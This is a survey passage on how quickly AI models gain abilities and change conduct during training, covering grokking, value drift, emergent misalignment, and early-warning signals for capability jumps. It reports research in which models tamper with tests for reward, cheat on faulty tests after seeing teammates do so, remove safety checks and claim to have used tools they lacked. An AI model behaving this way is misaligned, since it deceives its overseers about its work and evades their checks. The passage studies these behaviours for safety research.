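When Δ is 0.70, the model can learn from almost nothing but the five-step problems. But learning to find the next operation in a short list also raises Δ for longer lists. By the time Δ reaches 0.90, the 15-step problems have begun to provide a useful signal. The model has also come much closer to solving 45-step problems, but this progress is hidden because its success rate on them is still below 1%. Huang and colleagues call this sequence from shorter to longer problems an implicit curriculum because nobody put the problems in order. In practice,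 Δ is somewhat lower on longer lists because attention has more operations to choose from.

Whether progress is smooth depends on the gaps between problem lengths. The factor (1 − Δ) shrinks as the model masters a problem, so the model learns less and less from short problems. If the next problems are only a few times longer, the model starts learning from them before it stops learning from the shorter ones, and it keeps improving. If the gap is large, the model has almost stopped learning from the short problems before it starts learning from the long ones, so its progress plateaus.

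Huang and colleagues prove that, with large gaps, the time for success on the next length to reach 1% is proportional to d^(C − 1), where C is a constant that depends on the model's existing one-step skill. The rise from 1% to 99% takes time at most proportional to L, and the other factors are the same in both cases, ignoring logarithms. With many states, the rise is therefore abrupt. Moderate gaps shorten the initial wait by a factor that grows as a power of d.

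Their experiments support the predicted plateaus better than the predicted jumps. A small transformer trained on lists of 5, 15 and 45 operations learned them in turn, but one trained on lists of 5 and 35 had almost no success on the longer lists when training ended. The researchers then trained language models to multiply. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers, its success rate stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When it trained on every length from three to nine digits, it learned to multiply successively longer numbers. Training on more widely spaced lengths, such as three, six and nine digits, produced long plateaus and some delayed jumps, but success on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

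The theory also covers only problems that get harder by getting longer, but hard problems often need skills that easy ones do not. Even problems with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models mastered calculations that split evenly into parts before long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult at the same depth.

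### A new procedure or a sharper one

Sun and colleagues conclude from their factory experiment that reinforcement learning can teach a model a new procedure. The opposing view is that it sharpens existing abilities by raising the probability of correct solutions that the model already produced occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example of this, identifying 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts.

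The factory model failed in 128 attempts, which is stronger evidence of a new ability but not proof. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that 128 failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate of about 2.3%. If the factory model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, its average success rate could still have been about 1 in 4,000.

Two sample programs published by Sun and colleagues also suggest that the procedure was already partly familiar to the model. Before and after training, the model's plan was to go through the tape while tracking how much of the sequence it had found. The untrained model's program rejected the robot at the first wrong colour instead of continuing the search, and it left out required keywords. The trained model's program had neither error. In this example, training seems to have taught the model to carry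 out a familiar idea correctly in an unfamiliar language.

Researchers can separate the two views better if they know everything the model saw in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They pretrained it on examples that made only one replacement at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a string to a given letter. The harder strings needed too many replacements to fit within the output limit.

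On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. This is good evidence that the model built new procedures from old parts. The old parts mattered, because models that had rarely seen several reductions in a row during pretraining did not reliably learn shortcuts.

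*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that a language model developed no new strategies in a different task. The model was first taught two ways to solve arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Reinforcement learning then taught it which method suited which problem, and its accuracy quickly rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. These results may differ from those of Abdulsalam and colleagues because the model already knew a suitable method for every arithmetic problem, whereas the output limit made shortcuts necessary for the harder strings.

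Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Wang and colleagues consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. Training has only improved steps the model could already do, but the model can now solve a problem it almost always failed before.

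Another test is to look for the ability in the model without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that favouring a model's more probable answers can match reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this method on 120 harder competition problems and found no consistent gain. However, they recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning when they let the original model write most of each answer and used the trained model's choice at only about 4% of tokens. Favouring the original model's more probable answers was therefore not enough, but the model needed different choices at only a few tokens.

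The speed of improvement alone does not show whether a model has learned a new method or chosen one it already knew. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned new shortcuts gradually. Those that merge successive replacements began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single replacements around iteration 12,500. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model improved quickly by choosing between methods it already knew.

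### A person with a combination lock

A model that earns no reward is like a person trying to open a four-digit combination lock, because a failed attempt doesn't show how close it was to the right combination. Most experiments on human rule learning give people much more information. With two categories, a person who guesses is right half the time, and an error reveals the correct answer.

The person can still learn from failure by keeping track of the codes they have tried. After ruling out 5,000 of the 10,000 codes, they have twice the chance of success on the next attempt as on the first. Trabasso and Bower's students similarly used errors to exclude possible rules, although they soon forgot some of them. With GRPO, a model whose attempts all fail does not change, so it may keep making the same mistakes. It is closer to the learner in the original all-or-none theory, who is no nearer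 to the answer after a long wait.

After the first success, the person can write down the code and open the lock every time, whereas the model becomes only slightly more likely to succeed again. Its success rate therefore rises over many successes, even when the rise looks like a single discovery on a training curve.

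## Fine-tuning: how quickly a model's values and conduct change

A good test of an ability will show when a model has gained it. A model whose goal changes may keep all its abilities and use them for something else. If the old goal and the new one lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the difference appears only in situations that training did not include.

### Two goals with the same reward

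Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to avoid the obstacles and reach it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

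In the training levels, an agent that has learned to seek the coin and one that has learned to go right take the same steps and earn the same 10 points. Their reward curves are identical, so the curves can't show which goal an agent has learned, just as training accuracy did not show whether a transformer had learned a rule or memorised answers. A finer score would not help either, because the two agents behave the same way in these levels.

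Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Even then, it would be hard to tell from the reward curve which goal an agent had learned. An agent that always ran right and missed every randomly placed coin would have an average reward of 9.8 instead of 10. A developer would need to plot those few levels separately to notice the misses.

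How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and reports that agents found coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. Langosco and colleagues also used a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, and found that agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across a fairly large area. It can also be hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. One agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

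### When fine-tuning moves a model's values

The CoinRun results describe agents after training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning to find out when a language model's values change. They started with four pretrained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. These came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers. In the second stage, preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

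The researchers gave each checkpoint 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. They collected five answers to each question, and another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. In this study, a "value" is therefore an opinion expressed in a model's answers, which may differ from how the model would act.

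They used two measures:

drift size = average probability of a stance at the end of a stage − average probability at the start

drift time = steps until the stance is close to its highest or lowest level ÷ all steps in the stage

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that highest or lowest level. If a stage has 5,000 steps and a stance gets this close after 450, the drift time is 0.09.

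Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's opinions early in training. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When the same model trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer hardly increased, but that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. This difference matches the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People normally use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions.

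A drift time of 0.09 is too short to include a long plateau, so this change was fast but not abrupt. Drift time is also an imperfect measure of speed. Noise in a stance widens its confidence interval, which shortens the drift time, and a stance that peaks early and then falls back also has a short drift time.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation with standard datasets changes values very little, but their figures are less clear-cut. One method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27 and on immigration by 0.18, compared with 0.15 on immigration from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Another method, DPO, produced no shift above 0.13 on the three reported topics. All but one of the drift times they report for these topics are multiples of 0.07, which suggests about 14 checkpoints. That is too few to show whether an opinion moved steadily or jumped between two checkpoints.

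The shifts were probably small because the two answers in a standard pair tend to differ more in style than in opinion. The researchers therefore took 9,453 prompts from two standard datasets and had another language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each. When they marked the supportive answer as better, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. A third method, PPO, still changed almost nothing, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

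Google DeepMind has found something similar in much larger models. Its interpretability team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the production versions, which also go through reinforcement learning. Both sets scored similarly on tests that included harmful requests, moral dilemmas and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also covers only finished models, so it shows which stage matters most but not how fast behaviour changed during that stage.

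### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow harmful or incorrect data. Its discoverers describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, perhaps for teaching, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause it.

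Betley and colleagues also followed the change during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on either insecure or secure code, with five random starts each, and tested a checkpoint every 10 steps. Besides sampling answers, they measured the probability that the model gave to misaligned options, which can shift before any answer changes. These probabilities moved quickly in both groups at first. After about 40 steps, they kept rising steadily in the models trained on insecure code but levelled off or fell in the others.

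The rapid early movement also happened in the secure-code models, which never became misaligned. Without that comparison, it would have looked like the sudden onset of misalignment. On this finer measure, the part of the change specific to insecure code was gradual.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a different pattern in tests of checkpoints about every five steps during 40-step runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment scores barely changed until step 8 and then fell sharply. By step 8, the model had made 93% of its progress on writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

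Betley and colleagues had concluded that early stopping was unlikely to work, because task performance and misalignment were still changing together late in training. The two studies used different models and measures of alignment, so each conclusion may be correct for its own runs. A tendency may also grow steadily in the probabilities before it becomes visible in the sampled answers. In the DeepSeek run, the plateau was too short for checkpoints five steps apart to show whether the fall was abrupt.

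### A second look at the sudden internal change

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that emergent misalignment involves a sharp transition inside the model. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues retested this claim and asked whether a model can recover and then become misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and about 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and in another series they used the order safe, risky, safe. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's original ones. The simplest adapter consists of two lists of numbers, A and B. It multiplies its input by A to get a single number, then adds B to the model's activity in proportion to that number. Because the whole change lies in these two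 lists, researchers can follow its direction from step to step. Rao and colleagues also used an adapter with many more adjustable numbers.

To measure conduct, they asked eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second AI model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Misalignment appeared soon after training on risky answers began. Recovery looked even faster, with misalignment dropping steeply after five training steps on safe answers (40 examples). The model then seemed resistant to misalignment, since a second round of risky answers did not bring it back.

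Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The earlier result had therefore depended on answer length, which has nothing to do with safety. They do not establish how length had this effect. The model may have learned a different style from the longer answers, and training on the short risky answers may not have easily undone it.

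To measure the internal change, they looked for steps where the adapter's weights changed direction. At each step t, they drew one arrow from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier and another to the weights five steps later, then calculated the cosine of the angle between them. If the weights move in a straight line, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

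The first round of risky training had a clear spike at about step 200, but it did not match the rise in misalignment. Later rounds had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. In these runs, the turn that Turner and colleagues described was therefore not a reliable sign of a change in conduct.

Rao and colleagues' results show that a fast recovery can come from the way a dataset is built, and that a sharp turn in the weights need not mean a sharp turn in behaviour. The results fall short of a refutation, because the team tested only one model and measured conduct with eight questions and one AI judge. By their own description, they also compared the spike in the small adapter with misalignment scores from the larger one, which may change on a different timetable. Misaligned answers still appeared quickly, so the results do not show that conduct changed gradually.

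### Which questions go wrong

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment is predictable before fine-tuning starts. They ran the original model on the prompts it was about to train on, recorded its internal activity and averaged it. Then they measured how far the activity for each of 822 other prompts lay from this average:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two patterns of activity

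A prompt's distance is near 0 when the model represents it in much the same way as the training data. After fine-tuning, an AI judge scored how harmful the model's answer to each prompt was. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

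The strength of this result depends partly on how the researchers analysed the data. They averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the scatter between individual prompts. They also reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, though they found the pattern in many other layers. The judge's scores correlated at 0.60 with those of human raters, so some of the error comes from the measure of harm.

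An experiment on the format of the data supports their account. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) also found that a model's activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards.

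Models fine-tuned on similar kinds of data may share a mechanism for misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in all three versions. Restoring the five heads to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the financial version, but only from 39% to 23% in the medical one. Li and colleagues found less in common between models trained on advice and models trained on code.

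The researchers examined models only before and after fine-tuning, so these results show where misalignment spreads but not how quickly. They still matter for reading training curves, because if misalignment appears in answers to some questions before others, an average over all the questions could hide sudden changes.

### Learning to exploit a flawed reward

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what changes inside GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named "toxic persona", was normally active on quotations from morally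 dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better.

In models trained on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. The misalignment score stayed at 0% until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The internal measure therefore detected a change that the test of conduct missed. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the result does not show that the feature would rise before misalignment during a single training run.

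Li and colleagues object to the idea that these models take on an evil persona. When they told a model to be evil, it gave harmful answers whether or not a prompt resembled the training data, whereas a fine-tuned model's harmful answers depended on that resemblance. A persona feature could still play a part if some prompts activate it more than others.

Wang and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. They trained a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family on programming tasks by reinforcement learning, using a grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. An otherwise identical model trained with a stricter grader hardly ever tried to cheat.

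Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test throughout reinforcement learning, but two other tests showed that their conduct was changing. One asked questions that required tools the model did not have, to see whether it would pretend to have used them. The other gave it a chance to remove safety checks while pursuing another objective. Both kinds of misconduct became more common in the cheating model and less common in the other model. A developer who relied on the main test would have missed these changes because it did not cover either kind of misconduct.

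The link between reward hacking and broader misalignment is not always strong. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained openly available models on programming tasks with three exploitable flaws. When they described the flaws in the prompt, the models learned to exploit them in most runs, even though the prompt asked them not to. Broader misalignment followed inconsistently. For one run they report misalignment at every checkpoint. For the others they picked a checkpoint just after cheating had peaked, so those results cannot show whether the broader misalignment arose with the cheating or later.

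### Cheating that spreads without training

A model's conduct can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy a particular test and told agents to report a problem they could not solve. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having its code return the wrong answer for that one input.

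When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, so a problem that tempted one agent to cheat was likely to tempt the others too. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this by deciding how many accepted cheats each agent would see:

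| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example was enough for a large change in all three models. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not react this way and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The first row starts at 44%, far above the 7% for agents working alone, and another experiment suggests why. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example. Among team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence. Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission. Telling them that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The example also showed them how to pass a test that every honest solution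 failed, which may explain why rejection did not stop them.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents issued warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

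These changes happened without any training, so no training curve could have shown them. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were still more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%, so the change depended mostly on what the agent had just read.

### How fast, and how finely anyone can measure it

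The fastest change in these studies came after a model read a teammate's work once. During fine-tuning, opinions can shift within the first tenth of a stage, and harmful answers can appear within tens of steps. These changes are quick compared with a whole training run, but apart from the DeepSeek run, none of the studies clearly shows an abrupt change in conduct. In that run, the flat stretch lasted only eight steps.

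Most tests of conduct are too coarse to show whether a model changes abruptly or gradually. On a test with eight questions, a model that starts to answer one of them badly every time raises its misalignment rate by 12.5 percentage points, which would look like a sudden general decline on a plot. A fixed cut-off, such as an alignment score below 30, can also make a steady decline look like a jump, just as strict scoring can make gradual gains in ability look sudden.

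A test can also miss misalignment that is present. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 400 independent attempts, its true rate could still be about 0.7%. Repeated answers to the same eight questions are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. More attempts would not help if the questions cover the wrong kind of conduct. One of Golechha and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions, but misbehaved 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague.

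Developers face the same problem with models they are about to release. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

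## Tests of warning signals that forecast a jump

Nanda and colleagues traced hidden progress in a network that they already knew had generalised. A forecast has to work during training, before anyone knows whether a jump will come. To judge a forecast, a developer needs to know which event it predicts, how early the warning comes, and how often a warning comes in runs where the event never happens.

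The warning lead is the time between the alarm and the event. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the alarm sounds. A poor alarm can do well on either measure alone. One that sounds at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead, and one that never sounds has no false alarms.

False alarms matter most when the event is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs produce a certain ability, and the alarm sounds in 9 of those 10. If the false-alarm rate is 50%, it also sounds in 45 of the other 90 runs, so only one alarm in six is right. At a rate of 5%, about two in three are right.

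*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets rules for testing such alarms. An alarm may use only measurements taken so far and may sound only once per run. The event it forecasts must be defined as reaching a fixed level of performance. Howe first used half of each run's highest score, but an outlier late in one run spoiled that definition.

A test also needs runs in which the jump never happens. In some of these runs, training ended too soon, so an alarm may have correctly forecast a jump that more training would have produced. In others, the network learned a structure that blocks the ability, or the researcher deliberately made the ability impossible to learn. Deliberately blocked runs give the clearest count of false alarms, because no jump could have come later.

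### Forecasting when a network learns to copy

In the main experiment, Howe forecast when a small transformer would learn to copy from earlier in its input. Transformers do this with induction heads, which rely on an earlier layer that attends to the preceding token. Howe used the strength of this attention as the warning signal and raised the alarm when its score reached 0.10.

The networks learned an artificial language in which a fixed table gave the probability of each next token, and passages recurred at varying distances. Thirty two-layer transformers differed only in their random starts. Ten more trained on the same language without the repeated passages, so nothing in their training rewarded copying. Another five had a single layer, which is too few for an induction head.

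The event was a copying advantage of at least 2 nats in two tests in a row. With a 2-nat advantage, the network gives the right token about seven times the probability it would have without copying. The event occurred in all 30 networks, between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

For comparison, Howe tried an alarm that sounded when the training loss fell below a threshold, and chose the best threshold with hindsight:

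| | Attention to the preceding token | Best loss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between alarm and event | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Median warning lead | 975 steps | 50 steps |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the runs reach the alarm in exactly the order in which they later reach the event. Three invented runs show why this figure is not enough:

| | Event | Alarm A | Alarm B | Alarm C |
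|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5,800 | 4,825 | 5,750 | 1,000 |
| Run 2 | 6,400 | 5,425 | 6,350 | 1,000 |
| Run 3 | 7,000 | 6,025 | 6,950 | 1,000 |

Alarms A and B both perfectly predict the order in which the runs jump, but A gives 975 steps of warning and B gives only 50, by which point the jump has practically begun. Alarm C gives by far the longest warning but doesn't show which run will jump first. Howe had planned to compare the two real alarms by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

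A forecast should also beat the guess that a new run will behave like earlier ones with the same settings. That guess is fairly good here, because all 30 events fell within 1,750 steps of each other. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step forecast window, and the event fell inside it in all 15 of the others. The alarm therefore made the forecast about six times as precise, but the settings had already fixed most of the timing.

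Early copying scores did not help forecast the jump. They rose slightly before it, but the timing of this rise had almost no correlation with the timing of the jump (−0.03).

### Blind tests and a trap

Before training any new networks, Howe then publicly committed to the whole rule, under which the event should come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The first blind test used a wider network and a language with less repetition, and all ten events fell inside the window. The second used the original network and a new table of token probabilities, and nine of ten events fell inside it. The alarm did not go off in the six blocked runs that accompanied these tests.

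The warning signal had also not gone off in any of the 15 blocked runs of the main experiment, which surprised Howe. Howe had expected attention to the preceding token to develop even without repeated passages and cause false alarms. This attention didn't develop because the next token in this language depends only on the current one, so attending to earlier tokens helps only when passages repeat.

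Howe tested for false alarms with a language in which the next token depends on the preceding token as well as the current one. Attending to the preceding token therefore helps with ordinary prediction. Ten networks that could never learn to copy all set off the alarm, between steps 650 and 4,400. The alarm had been detecting a component that copying needs but that other tasks can need too.

A combined alarm solved this problem by sounding only when a network showed both attention to the preceding token and a slight copying ability at the same test. It sounded in none of the ten blocked networks. In ten networks that learned to copy, it sounded a median of 1,900 steps before the jump, and the order of the alarms matched the order of the jumps exactly. The copying signal alone would not have worked, because it went off briefly and too early in two of those ten.

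Howe chose the combination before running the test, which makes the result more convincing than if it had come from a fix made afterwards. But Howe also designed the trap, and a language in which both signals are useful without leading to copying might cause the combined alarm to fail too. The combined alarm had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs altogether, but even if future runs resemble these, the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

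### An alarm at 84% of the way

The fixed lead of about 975 steps between alarm and event turned out to depend on how fast the networks learned. Howe found that halving the learning rate made this lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of items per step made it 2.35 times as long. The blind tests had succeeded partly because their changes hardly affected the speed of learning.

The ratio of the two times was much steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, with a range from 73.9% to 89.8%. This gives a simple rule:

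time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe noticed this only after seeing the data, so a third blind test followed, at a learning rate not used before. The forecast was that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and it did in all five runs.

If the rule held for a large model, an alarm on day 42 of training would mean an event on about day 50, probably between days 47 and 57. That would be enough time to save a checkpoint, test the model more often or pause the run, but not to develop a new safeguard.

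The 84% figure may not carry over to other cases. It depends on the alarm's threshold, and the alarm would sound earlier if that were set below 0.10. The rule also counts time from the first step of training, which makes little sense if the data that teach an ability arrive halfway through. Howe has no established explanation for the figure, but suggests that copying may have to compete with other things the network is learning.

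Larger models at least show the same order of events. Howe examined public checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo and OLMo-2, two generations of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In all three families, attention to the preceding token appeared before copying. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at one billion tokens showed this attention but no copying. Copying first appeared in a checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, so the gaps between checkpoints are too wide to test the 84% rule. The five Pythia models all began to copy at about the same number of tokens, as expected from their shared settings, and none was a blocked run.

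### Forecasts that failed when training changed

Howe had developed these methods on 466 earlier runs of networks that can grok. Some were transformers learning modular arithmetic and others were simple networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some of the runs, Howe had altered the training, for example by holding the weight norm fixed, which changed how long the networks took to generalise by a factor of up to about 100.

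Forecasting worked well as long as networks were trained in the usual way. An alarm that combined several measurements had a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before the jump. It did not go off in networks whose structure prevented generalisation. On new runs, the lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then fitted alarms to ordinary training runs and tested them on the altered ones. An alarm based on the weight norm gave no warning, because the altered training held the norm at levels where ordinary networks never generalise. The combined alarm also failed, because it relied on measurements such as the norm to avoid false alarms, and the altered training had changed those measurements.

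A simpler alarm, based on one probe of the network's features, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning. But it was prone to false alarms in networks that seemed about to generalise and never did. So the checks that make an alarm reliable under one training recipe can make it useless under another, which is a serious problem for developers who change their recipe with every model.

Howe partly overcame this by adding a range of weight norms taken from earlier experiments on why grokking is delayed, rather than fitted to the runs at hand. This alarm still gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs and missed no events, but it required knowing how the weight norm affects grokking. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic failed on handwritten digits, and vice versa.

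One signal looked far better than the rest. It used only the pattern of activity inside the network, without correct answers, and gave 34,200 steps of warning in a first round of validation. Howe then ran a pre-registered confirmation, publishing the predictions and scoring method before the data existed. In this test, the signal went off in new blocked networks. Individual runs showed that it had mostly been detecting whether Howe had altered the training, not whether generalisation was coming.

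In one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm could keep false alarms below 5%. The blocked networks in that set had built the structure needed to generalise, and they showed more signs of progress than networks that were about to succeed.

### Oscillations, curvature and geometry

Other researchers have looked for signals that do not require finding a particular component. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, 2023) used oscillations in the training loss. They trained transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps, and compared this with accuracy on unseen sums at step 10,000.

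Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used the curvature of the loss surface, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. To measure it, the computer takes one training step on a batch A and then one on a batch B, returns to the starting point and takes the same two steps in the opposite order. The signal is

distance between the two end points / (length of step A × length of step B)

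In a network with only one weight, suppose the weight starts at 0. Batch A pulls it towards 1 and batch B towards −1, each by a tenth of the remaining distance. With A first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then back by 0.11, to −0.01. With B first, it ends at +0.01. The end points are 0.02 apart, and the signal is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2. If the pulls did not depend on the distance, there would be no curvature, and the weight would end at 0 in either order.

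Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured the geometry of a network's internal features near its output, where test items with the same answer form a cluster. The signal is the average squared distance between the centres of different clusters divided by the average squared spread within them. It rises as the network learns to keep different answers apart, and it counts as a warning when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

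Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, recorded the probability that a network gave the right answer to each of 100 training items. They fitted a linear model to how the spread of these probabilities changed over a short stretch of training. A large error means the network's behaviour is changing in an unusual way. Their method signals a warning if the error stays above ten times its usual level for two stretches in a row.

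| Signal | Study | Warning lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early oscillations in the loss | Notsawo and colleagues | Available at step 400, but gives no time for the jump | Not measured |
| Curvature of the loss surface | Xu | 200 to 112,000 steps | Six runs that never grokked, but no clear count of alarms |
| Geometry of features | Golwala | 950 steps on average over eight runs | Not measured |
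| Spread of answer probabilities | Wang and colleagues | Median of 1,068 steps | 6 of 12 runs |

The oscillations can at most show whether a network will generalise. Even that evidence is weak, because Notsawo and colleagues rely mainly on the resemblance between a map of oscillation and a map of later accuracy. The networks on these maps also had different learning rates and weight decays, which a developer would know before training starts. A better test would compare runs with identical settings, as Howe's does.

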